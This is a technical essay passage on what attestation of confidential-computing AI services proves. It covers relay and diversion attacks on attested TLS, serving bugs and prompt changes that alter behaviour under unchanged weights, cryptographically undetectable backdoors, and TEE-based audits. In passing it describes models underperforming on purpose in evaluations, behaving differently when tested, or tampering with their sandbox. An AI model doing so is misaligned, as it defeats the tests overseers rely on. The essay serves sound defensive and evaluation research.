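Apple's software still had flaws after publication. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts how a security researcher, Drinor, used Apple's research environment to find a serious one, CVE-2026-20685.

Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's chips without confidential virtual machines, but the phone relies on attestation in much the same way. When one of its servers starts, the first program fetches a configuration, then downloads and unpacks the signed bundles that contain the rest of the system. The program used the file names inside certain archives without checking them, so a malicious archive could place files outside its intended folder, with full system privileges, before the server's normal protections were running. A validation step that might have caught this was empty in the published source code, and an attacker who supplied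 the configuration could omit the hash that would have verified the archive.

Drinor showed that he could write files during start-up and redirect the server's telemetry, including data about AI requests, to a server he controlled. The discovery earned him $150,000. In the description recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, Apple says only that an attacker "in a privileged network position may be able to leak sensitive information". Apple fixed the problem in release 5E290.3. GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) rates it 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, though the integrity rating is hard to reconcile with writing files as the most privileged user.

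The research environment runs a genuine Apple image in a virtual machine, not on the servers that answer iPhones. Telemetry is also different from the text of a request, since Apple's design lets only pre-approved log fields leave a server. The demonstration is therefore not evidence that anyone read a user's prompts, or that an outsider could easily have reached the necessary position in Apple's network.

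Apple's advisory does not settle whether a phone could have distinguished an altered server from a clean one. The vulnerable start-up program was part of the software Apple had published, so its presence would have matched the log. The files it wrote would have shown up only if the attested values covered the server's configuration and the writable part of its disk, or if something else detected the change. The case shows that a clean server could match the public log exactly and still contain a serious flaw, but it does not prove that attestation approved an altered server.

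Apple had released the source code, so Drinor could see that the validation step was empty. On a closed service, the same flaw might have lasted much longer.

### A fresh report about an old launch

The processor computes the launch measurement only once, at launch. If an attacker takes over the virtual machine an hour later through an ordinary software bug, the next report will still contain the same measurement and a valid signature. *SoK* (2025), a survey of whom the users of confidential virtual machines must trust, describes attestation as a way to verify a workload's initial state. An attacker who gets in before the program requests its first report can do even more damage, by making the program present the attacker's encryption key as its own.

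A fresh report can contain an old measurement. Suppose the clinic sends a nonce on a Monday and receives a signed report that includes it. The clinic then knows that the processor signed the report after the nonce was sent. But if the virtual machine started in March, the measurement still describes what the processor loaded in March, even if the clinic repeats the check every hour. Only some fields, such as the current firmware version, describe the machine as it is now.

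Regularly restarting from the measured image removes an intruder who has left nothing on disk, and tools such as dm-verity make it harder to leave anything on the system disk. Hashes recorded in a virtual TPM can reveal newly loaded programs. Neither method reliably detects an attacker who exploits a program already in memory and adds no files.

A report must still be fresh, as Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's system showed. At the time, the report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then set up a fake server anywhere. Every phone that connected to it would have accepted the old report and sent its messages to the attacker. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally limits the damage from one stolen session key to one session, but without a freshness check,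 a single theft would have worked indefinitely.

Meta's fix was to include in each report a random number that the phone generates at the start of every TLS connection. Trail of Bits writes that this ties each report to a specific connection and prevents replay. It does prevent the replay of stored reports, but an attacker between the phone and the server can pass the phone's random number to a genuine TEE and obtain a new report. Whether the report belongs to the connection then depends on what else it covers.

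### Which machine is at the other end

The report has no field for the processor's location or owner. The verifier can identify the processor that signed the report from its chip identifier, but the customer needs a separate list to know which company has that processor. Some cloud providers prefer to hide the identifier, and AMD lets them use a signing key that omits it. If the law requires the clinic to keep patient notes in the country, the clinic would need separate proof of location, because a valid report is not evidence that it has complied.

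Private Processing had this gap too. WhatsApp's app would accept a report from any genuine AMD server running the approved image, even one that did not belong to Meta. Trail of Bits rated this a high-severity issue. Ownership matters because AMD chips may not all be equally secure. Hess and colleagues warn that advanced attackers may be able to compromise individual chips by physical means. They recommended that Meta document the custody of each processor and admit only those it physically holds. Meta has since begun publishing the identities of its authorised machines in external logs.

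The same weakness exists in the protocols that carry attestation reports over the internet. A web browser verifies which site it has reached using a certificate that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed attested TLS protocols, including one from Intel and a proposed internet standard, that replace that certificate with an attestation report. The customer learns what software is running but no longer verifies the server's identity.

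An attacker who controls the network can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. Sardar and his co-authors call this a diversion attack. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, defines the attacker as someone who also holds the attestation key of one machine, anywhere in the world. The clinic may have chosen a cloud provider for its well-guarded buildings, but this attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine in a basement elsewhere.

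*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible. It proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, so that customers can verify the owner as well as the chip. The argument is reasonable if secrecy is the only concern, but for the clinic with a legal duty about location, diversion to a perfectly secure server abroad would still be a problem.

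### Connections that end in the wrong place

In a relay attack, the genuine server produces a genuine report, but the customer's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025) say the missing requirement is a guarantee that the secure channel terminates inside the TEE.

The cause is how TLS creates its keys. The customer's computer generates a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server generates a secret number y and sends gʸ. Each side can then compute gˣʸ and derive the keys for the conversation from it. An eavesdropper sees gˣ and gʸ but cannot feasibly compute gˣʸ from them. The server also signs the exchange with a longer-lasting authentication key.

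An attestation report that covers the customer's nonce and the server's authentication key is not tied to the connection if an attacker has obtained the private half of that key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker can choose a different secret, z, sign the exchange, and present a genuine report for the nonce and the key. All the customer's checks pass, because the signature is valid and nothing in the report depends on z. The conversation now depends on gˣᶻ, which the attacker can compute. The attacker can then forward each request to the real service and return the real answer, so the customer has no reason to suspect anything.

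*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways to tie a report to a TLS connection when the server produces the report during the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up the keys. They include using the customer's nonces, the server's public key and several combinations. The paper uses ProVerif, a tool that analyses mathematical models of protocols, to prove that all seven are open to relay attacks. The model assumes a server on which the diversion problem is already fixed, so the two weaknesses are separate.

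The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists a flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697*, the attestation report covers a temporary TLS key but not the channel itself, so an attacker who extracts that key can relay or divert the connection. Researchers told the vendor in October 2025, and the public vulnerability catalogue listed the flaw in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In July 2026, a group of engineers withdrew a proposed internet standard with the same weakness.

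How much this matters depends largely on how an attacker would get the key. *TEE Anchor* regards a protocol as robust if its reports cover the server's certificate, and argues that under its assumptions the key could leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues describe other routes, including bugs in the protected software, poor random numbers and keys that an operator supplies from outside. The audit findings at WhatsApp make software bugs in a TEE look realistic. Still, the attack on a server-key binding requires the attacker to get the key first, whereas a report that covers only a nonce gives no protection against relay even when every key is safe.

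Sardar and colleagues also compare the 7.5 rating with the lower ratings of several attacks on the hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in the field. That comparison is less persuasive, because the scoring system lowers the rating of any attack that requires physical access, regardless of the damage it does.

Press reports went further, with SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* presenting the problem as one with the whole technology. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction and left the hardware and attestation itself intact. Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but his explanation of the cause is sound. During the handshake, the server has to produce its report before the key that will encrypt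 the customer's data exists, so even a genuine report from a correctly working processor cannot cover that key.

Van Lare's remedy is to attest each machine first, give a shared secret only to machines that pass, and build the connection from that secret. This stops a relay by an ordinary computer, which never receives the secret. His claim that it also makes diversion impossible is too strong, because an attacker who holds a real machine's attestation key can produce evidence that passes and then receive the secret. Preventing that requires a check on which machines are eligible.

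Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake, when both sides have the final keys and the report can cover a value derived from them. Trail of Bits had already suggested a scheme of this kind to Meta. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues listed an updated Meta specification that combines a nonce with the server's public key, which they consider still vulnerable. They also consider Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, vulnerable. Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake that month.

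In TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, the TEE attests that it generated the server's half of the key exchange, the gʸ for that connection. The customer's computer holds back all data until it has verified this. An attacker who substitutes another value fails the check, even with a stolen authentication key. The server keeps its ordinary certificate, so the customer verifies the server's name as well as its software. Applications need no changes, and small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an existing design that wraps one encrypted connection inside another.

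## Why attesting a model does not show that it is safe or behaves as before

Suppose the clinic has dealt with freshness and location, and its connection really does end inside the right TEE. The service operator advertises an attested model that has passed its safety tests. The clinic might reason like this:

1. The attestation report covers the model's weights.
2. The hash of those weights matches the published model.
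3. The same weights give the same behaviour.
4. Testers examined that model and found it safe.
5. So this service is safe.

Engineers can make steps 1 and 2 true. Step 3 is false as it stands. Step 4 can be true of a particular test, but step 5 does not follow from it.

### How weights get into a report

A large model's weights normally reach the TEE after launch, so the operator has to bind them to the launch measurement separately.

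One option is to put the weights on a disk with a dm-verity hash tree and include the tree's root hash in the launch measurement. If the host then alters a single weight, the read fails, but every new model needs a new reference value.

A measured program can instead hash the weights when it loads them. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an open-source model server that does this in a confidential virtual machine. The server puts the hash of the weight file in the report's short field or in a run-time log. The processor signs whatever hash the server supplies, so the clinic can believe the hash only because the launch measurement identifies the server and anyone can read the server's code.

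Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a longer chain for WhatsApp's AI service. The launch measurement covers a small start-up file system, which contains the hash of the main disk. Software on the main disk checks the weights, the system prompts and other files against signed entries from an outside log before loading them. It then adds those entries to the evidence that the phone receives.

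A clinic that checks only the launch measurement has identified the server program but may know nothing about the model. If the model's owner releases the weights' decryption key only to an attested machine, the owner can check the machine, but the clinic still does not learn which weights the owner unlocked.

### What a matching hash identifies

For an open-weight model, someone can download the published file, hash it and compare the result with the attested hash. A match shows that the service loaded an exact copy. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because converting the same model to a lower precision or another file format also changes the hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by converting the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and converted versions.

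A closed model has no public file to compare against. The clinic can confirm, in Imamura's words, that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

The hash of a closed model still has some value. If it appears in a public log, the clinic can tell that it is getting the same weights as last week and as other customers, though not whether those weights are any good.

### The same weights can behave differently

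A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the service computes

p = F(w, a, t)

where w is the weights, a is any adapter, t is the text so far, and p is a list of probabilities for the next token. The serving code carries out F at some numerical precision, and a sampling step then picks a token from p. The text t contains much more than the user's question. It usually begins with the operator's system prompt, and it may include documents and the results of other programs. A hash of the weights fixes only w.

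| What else shapes the answer | What it is | What could go wrong at the clinic, with the weights unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text | A new limit of 50 words makes summaries omit allergies |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights for a particular task | An adapter trained on adults' notes handles children's notes badly |
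| Numerical precision | How finely the chips round each number | Rounding reverses the order of two almost equally likely words |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness goes into choosing each token | The same note produces a different summary each time |
| Retrieved documents | Text that the service looks up and adds | The service finds last year's dosing guideline |
| Tools | Programs that the model can call | A calculator returns a dose based on pounds |
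| Serving code | Software that spreads the work over chips and selects tokens | A bug discards the most likely word |

Schnabl and colleagues measured some of these effects on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a 4-bit version running in a TEE answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a graphics processor. The two set-ups differed in how much text they allowed as well as in precision. Rates of toxic output were nearly the same, at 2.4% and 2.6%, so a change of set-up can lower one score a lot and barely affect another. Even with the same 4-bit weights, accuracy on three ordinary-processor set-ups ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling.

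Attestation can cover many of these factors if the operator puts the prompt, adapters, settings and serving code in the measured software, which makes step 3 much more plausible. But the clinic's notes and any retrieved documents change with each request, and tools may run on other machines.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Two companies have published accounts of services whose behaviour changed for reasons other than new weights. Neither account describes a service running in a TEE, but both show changes that a hash of the weights would miss.

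Anthropic found that three overlapping faults had degraded its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone".

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some people were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server.

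The second came from a faulty configuration that engineers deployed on 25 August to servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit precision. Different parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely token. Engineers had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding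 the most likely tokens. The method could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

If the weights stayed the same, as Anthropic's explanation implies, their hash would have too. A measurement that also covered the serving code would have changed with the late August deployments, but it would have changed with any harmless update as well. The misrouting would have been even harder to detect, because each server could have produced a valid report about its own configuration.

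The compiler bug is the strongest evidence against step 3. Anthropic found that it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Batch sizes usually depend on how many other people's requests arrive at the same time, so a customer could not have predicted the quality of an answer even from a complete measurement of the software.

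Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also slowed the investigation, since they limit when engineers may read users' conversations. A similar decline in a confidential service would be even harder to investigate, because its engineers are not meant to see any conversations. They would depend even more on users reporting bad answers and on continuous tests of the live service.

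### The change to Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people on the social network X. In May 2025 it began repeatedly bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI's explanation was a change to the system prompt. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, someone made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against xAI's policies. The company did not name the person responsible. It did say that the change had bypassed its code review for prompts, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports. There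 had been a similar episode in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) notes that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt that time too.

xAI promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and it began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders read a prompt, but it does not prove that the live service uses that text. Attestation could supply the missing link. If the TEE refused any prompt whose hash was not in a public log, an employee could not have changed Grok's instructions at night without either stopping the service or leaving a public record.

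This would not protect against a harmful prompt that the company itself approves. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Reading a prompt in advance is not a reliable safeguard either. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. Finding out what a new line does therefore requires testing the whole system, including the prompt.

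### A backdoored model also has a valid hash

Even if the clinic asks the operator to test the complete configuration, the test could still miss behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only on inputs with a secret feature, called a trigger. A backdoored model, like any other backdoored software, still gets a valid attestation report. If the owner published the backdoored weights, the hash will also match the published model.

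In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors are infeasible to detect. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to learn how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves their loan. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications and find nothing wrong.

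They give two constructions, with different assumptions.

The first construction works for any classifier and defeats a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a small component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Only the holder of the secret signing key can produce valid signatures, so it is infeasible for anyone else to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The construction is not designed to hide the component from someone who inspects the network.

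The second defeats even a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for much simpler networks. Their main example has one hidden layer and the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and then learns the output weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction built into it. Adding the secret key to any input x shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and flips the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require efficiently solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for another common type of one-layer network assumes the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

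In these networks the attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who verified the training run but not the source of its randomness would still receive a backdoored model. An attested training run could prevent this attack if the measured program generated the random numbers itself. It would not protect a customer who also relies on the outside company to choose the training method.

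Neither result shows that any commercial service contains a backdoor, and the paper does not prove that someone could hide one in a large language model from an expert who has the weights. But the first construction is more relevant to the clinic, because the clinic can only send notes and read summaries.

A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), proves a limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. Such an attacker needs enough labelled examples for ordinary training to learn the trigger rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too, so any rule that is easy to install this way is also feasible for the defender to recover. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction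 both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This is less reassuring than it sounds for a customer of a hosted model, because Kaneko's defender has the weights and a representative set of triggers, both of which the clinic lacks. The proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, because those use the random numbers or the weights themselves. A company can write to the weights of its own model directly.

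### Why a good score may not carry over to use

Hidden triggers are an extreme case. More ordinary reasons also separate a test result from what the clinic will experience.

The simplest limit of testing is sample size. If a test of 500 discharge notes produces no dangerous summaries, the failure rate on similar notes is probably below about 0.6%, because a test at that rate would produce none only 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A group of clinics that summarises 10,000 notes a month could still see up to 60 dangerous summaries a month. The calculation also assumes that the test notes resemble the real ones, so it doesn't cover kinds of notes that the test left out, such as those in another language.

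The model's training data may also have included the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and other work showing that such leaks inflate scores. Developers can also choose which results to publish. The paper mentions a leading company that tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one.

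Schnabl and colleagues add that a model might intentionally underperform in an evaluation, in which case a test for dangerous abilities would give too low a result. More generally, a model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each while its weights, and therefore its hash, stay the same.

A TEE can support a claim of this form: "this model scored s on test T". The clinic wants to know whether "this model is safe" for its patients. To get from one to the other, the clinic needs reasons to believe that:

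- T resembles the clinic's own notes and includes the errors that would harm a patient;
- the scoring method recognises those errors;
- the live service uses the configuration that took the test;
- nobody picked the score from a larger set of worse ones;
- the model had not seen T and did not treat it differently from real work.

Several groups have designed systems that use TEEs to supply parts of this list.

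### Signing the score inside a TEE

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge run the test itself inside a TEE. Their design suits cases where a developer will not hand over its weights and an auditor will not reveal its test questions.

1. The TEE starts from a public image, creates an encryption key, and proves by attestation that the key belongs to it.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
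3. The TEE hashes everything, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to that score, and the statement goes into a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE confirms that the loaded weights have the hash in the log and stops if they don't. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the prompt, the response and the score.

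The final step guards against both fraud and accidents, since an operator can easily deploy the wrong version by mistake. If a clinic received a dangerous summary, it could also use the record to show a regulator exactly which audited model had produced it.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested the 4-bit Llama model on general knowledge, summarisation and toxic requests, with 500 prompts for each. It worked but was slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second in the TEE against 202 on a graphics processor. At cloud prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, but that is the ratio for the cores without a TEE, and the ratio with the TEE is about 48. Most of the cost comes from running a language model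 on an ordinary processor. The researchers expect a version on confidential graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

The design gives strong evidence that a particular model achieved a particular score, provided the hardware is sound. One weakness is that it lets the developer test the small 4-bit version and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the first approximates the second. The signed link between them proves that one came from the other but not that they behave alike, and in this experiment their accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points. A careful customer should insist on a score for the version it will use.

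### Attesting a property instead of a hash

Imamura, who works at the confidential computing company Acompany, proposes property-based attestation for closed programs. The customer receives evidence that the program has some property without seeing the program.

For ordinary software this takes two TEEs. One compiles the secret source code and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the finished program's measurement. The other runs checks on the same source and signs a statement linking its hash to the results. The customer confirms that both statements refer to the same source and that the running service's measurement matches the finished program's. The tools that compile and check the code must be open to inspection, because otherwise the customer would only be trusting a different secret program.

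A language model's weights need no compiling, so the scheme is simpler. A TEE runs a benchmark on the weights, such as one that measures how well the model resists malicious instructions in its input, and signs a certificate containing the score and the hash of the weights. The live service reports the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the customer looks for the certificate with the same hash. The developer can issue the certificate once and use it for any number of deployments.

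Imamura built a much smaller demonstration that runs inside SGX, Intel's older type of TEE. It checks the syntax of a Python script, scans the script for security problems, and then produces a valid signed report. This shows that the certificate is practical to make for a light check, but the language-model version remains a sketch.

According to the paper, a certificate based on a formal proof supports a theorem under stated assumptions, while one based on a campaign of random tests records only that no failure turned up in that campaign. A benchmark score is closer to the random tests.

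Imamura also warns that developers can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and its developer tests it on 27 random samples of 500 questions. Chance alone would typically put the best score between four and five percentage points above the true rate, and the TEE would sign that score like any other. Imamura advises customers to specify which audit they require rather than accept whatever certificate the developer offers. A rule that every audit must be entered in a public log before it starts would also help, because missing results would then be visible.

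### Keeping the questions secret from the developer

Trask and colleagues focus on leaked tests. An evaluator who sends questions to a closed model through its normal interface reveals them to the developer, and even an honest developer might accidentally include them in later training data. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models.

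Their pilot, published in November 2026, involved Google, the software non-profit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in a confidential virtual machine on Google's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The evaluators sent it encrypted prompts from a reserve of the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, an institute for AI evaluation, decrypted and judged the outputs. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

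Both sides also had code they preferred not to show. The design lets each party hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the TEE.

The result shows that two organisations can test a secret model on secret questions. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. They found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review was a bigger burden.

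The protection of the questions depends on Google to an uncomfortable degree. Gemini's software contained proprietary parts that the team could not remove, so nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of the code, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. Google was the model's developer, the cloud provider and part of the checking process in a test meant to hide the questions from the developer. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and plan to improve it. For now, the pilot protects the questions better than sending them through the normal interface would, but less than its description as a cryptographic guarantee suggests.

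The TEE also shuts down after the test. A secret test makes the score more believable, but the clinic would still need something like the hash check in *Attestable Audits* to know that the model answering its questions is the one that was tested.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day help contain a very capable model during testing. They suggest that if the model tried to change its weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. A launch measurement cannot detect changes made after launch, so the machine would need separate, continuous checks that the model could not disable.

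### Logging the prompts and the model

WhatsApp's Private Processing is the largest service here that logs hashes of its prompts and models. The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days examining its message summaries in the first half of 2025, separately from Trail of Bits' audit (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*).

The service had one prompt for summarising long conversations, one for short conversations, and one for a second model that checks whether summaries comply with Meta's standards. The summary prompts were fixed templates with a single gap for the user's messages. The reviewers read all of them and judged them fit for their tasks. They also judged the two models fit, although they thought a model trained specifically for summaries might do better than the general-purpose Llama 3 8B Instruct that Meta had chosen.

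The reviewers also considered how Meta itself might abuse the system. An insider could add an instruction to the user's text, such as one telling the model to produce a link that would leak the conversation when clicked. The reviewers concluded that this attack would fail because the evidence that phones check covers the software that assembles the prompt, a protection that Grok lacked in May 2025. Swapping the model's weights would fail for the same reason.

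Attesting a model does not cover the messages it receives. Someone in a group chat can disguise an instruction to the model as an ordinary message, and no log can list such messages in advance. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that an attacker who joined a conversation late might use this to extract earlier messages, a problem that Meta has since fixed. They consider the general weakness common to all language models. In Meta's service the damage is limited because the model has no access to sensitive functions.

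The phone verifies the hashes of the models and prompts, but at the time of the review, outsiders could read the contents only under a non-disclosure agreement. The October 2026 edition of Meta's white paper still classes the models and prompts as private. An ordinary user can therefore check that Meta has logged a prompt, but must rely on NCC Group's opinion about what it contains. That opinion applies to the prompts of early 2025, and no outsider may have read the prompts logged since then.

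Bakos Lang and colleagues saw this problem and asked Meta to set up a precise framework for repeated outside reviews, to give assurance that the model and prompts "behave as advertised". They also suggested depositing the private files with a third party, so that an investigator could later determine exactly what the TEE had been running.

Meta's list of logged items has grown to include the thresholds for certain integrity checks and a list of trending topics, which gives an idea of how many inputs can affect an answer. The service can now also search the web, and nobody can log the contents of a web page in advance.

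A clinic with enough bargaining power could combine parts of these designs. It would write its own test from old discharge notes and keep the notes secret. A doctor would mark the facts that each summary must contain. The operator would run the test in a TEE on the exact weights, prompt, precision, settings and serving code that it uses for the clinic. If any of their hashes changed, the score would be invalid until the operator repeated the test. The signed result might be that this configuration omitted an allergy in 2 of 500 notes. A doctor would still have to decide whether that is good enough, and whether someone should read every summary before it reaches a patient.

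## What stays visible when the content is encrypted

The clinic can now have good evidence about which software reads its notes and how well that software performs, but its use of the service is still visible. Several companies can tell when the clinic sent a request and roughly how much text it contained, even if none of them can read the text. Engineers call this information metadata, which means everything about a request except its content, such as the sender, time, size and frequency.

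Metadata can be sensitive by itself. A burst of long requests from a clinic on a Sunday night suggests an emergency. If the clinic treats only one disease, anyone who can match a request to a patient's appointment has probably learned the diagnosis.

| Observer | Facts available in the clinic example |
| --- | --- |
| The network (the clinic's internet provider, or someone on its Wi-Fi) | The addresses of the clinic and the service; the time, size and direction of every encrypted packet |
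| The cloud provider | The same packets at the other end, which machine handles them, and how busy that machine is |
| The service operator | The clinic's account, usually the model it asked for, and any logs that the program in the TEE sends out |
| The billing system | The account, the date, the model, and the number of tokens in each prompt and reply |

Encryption does little to hide length. A ten-page record makes a larger upload than a one-page letter, so the internet provider can estimate the length of the prompt. Billing records are more exact, because a service that charges by the token has to count tokens inside the TEE and report the totals to the operator, who may keep them for years.

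Some of this exposure is hard to avoid, because the equipment between the clinic and the TEE needs a destination for the traffic it forwards. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design for clusters of confidential machines in which the network, storage and scheduling software all stay outside the protected boundary. Routing information such as host names can travel beside the encrypted request.

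### What the program sends out itself

Engineers need to know whether a service is working, so the program in the TEE sends out logs and counters. In WhatsApp's Private Processing, according to Meta, a text log leaves the TEE only if it matches an approved pattern, and the filters are part of the attested software. Structured records can include a request number, the operation and the type of any error. Numeric counters leave unfiltered after the responsible engineers have reviewed them. Meta also receives overall figures for CPU and memory use, and for GPU load, temperature and power draw, at a time resolution it considers safe.

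These figures reveal little about any one person when a machine serves thousands, but if it served only the clinic, they would amount to a record of the clinic's working day. Logs are also an obvious target for attackers, and the flaw in Apple's servers, CVE-2026-20685, exposed request data through telemetry.

The user's own device can leak as well. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's app could write sensitive data to logs that Meta's engineers could search. The data included the token that lets a user in anonymously and, after certain errors, the body of the TEE's reply. Hess and colleagues rated the issue low severity. Meta had not resolved it by the end of the review and said it relied on code review and collecting as little data as possible.

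WhatsApp's TEE sends out some content by design. If a request requires current information, the model in the TEE writes up to five search queries of at most 100 characters each. Meta receives them in readable form and passes them to a search company. Meta says it does not associate the queries with the user's identity, and users can read them afterwards or switch the feature off. The feature would be a poor choice for a clinic, because a query that combines a rare disease with a small town could identify the patient without an account name.

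### Guessing the topic of an encrypted reply

Packet sizes and timing can reveal more than the length of a text. Most AI services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS keeps the size of each piece almost unchanged:

size(encrypted) = size(readable) + C

where C is a small constant. Suppose the service streams "No known allergies." as four tokens of 2, 6, 10 and 1 characters, counting spaces. If C is 80 bytes, the encrypted pieces are 82, 86, 90 and 81 bytes long. Anyone who can see the traffic can subtract 80 and recover the lengths. This is not a fault in TLS, which was never meant to hide sizes.

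Two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a topic from such patterns. For each of 28 commercially hosted models, they did the following:

1. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times with small changes in spacing.
2. They mixed in about 11,700 unrelated questions from the website Quora, each sent once.
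3. They recorded the encrypted replies and kept only the sizes of the pieces and the gaps between them.
4. They trained three types of classifier to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest, and tested them on versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

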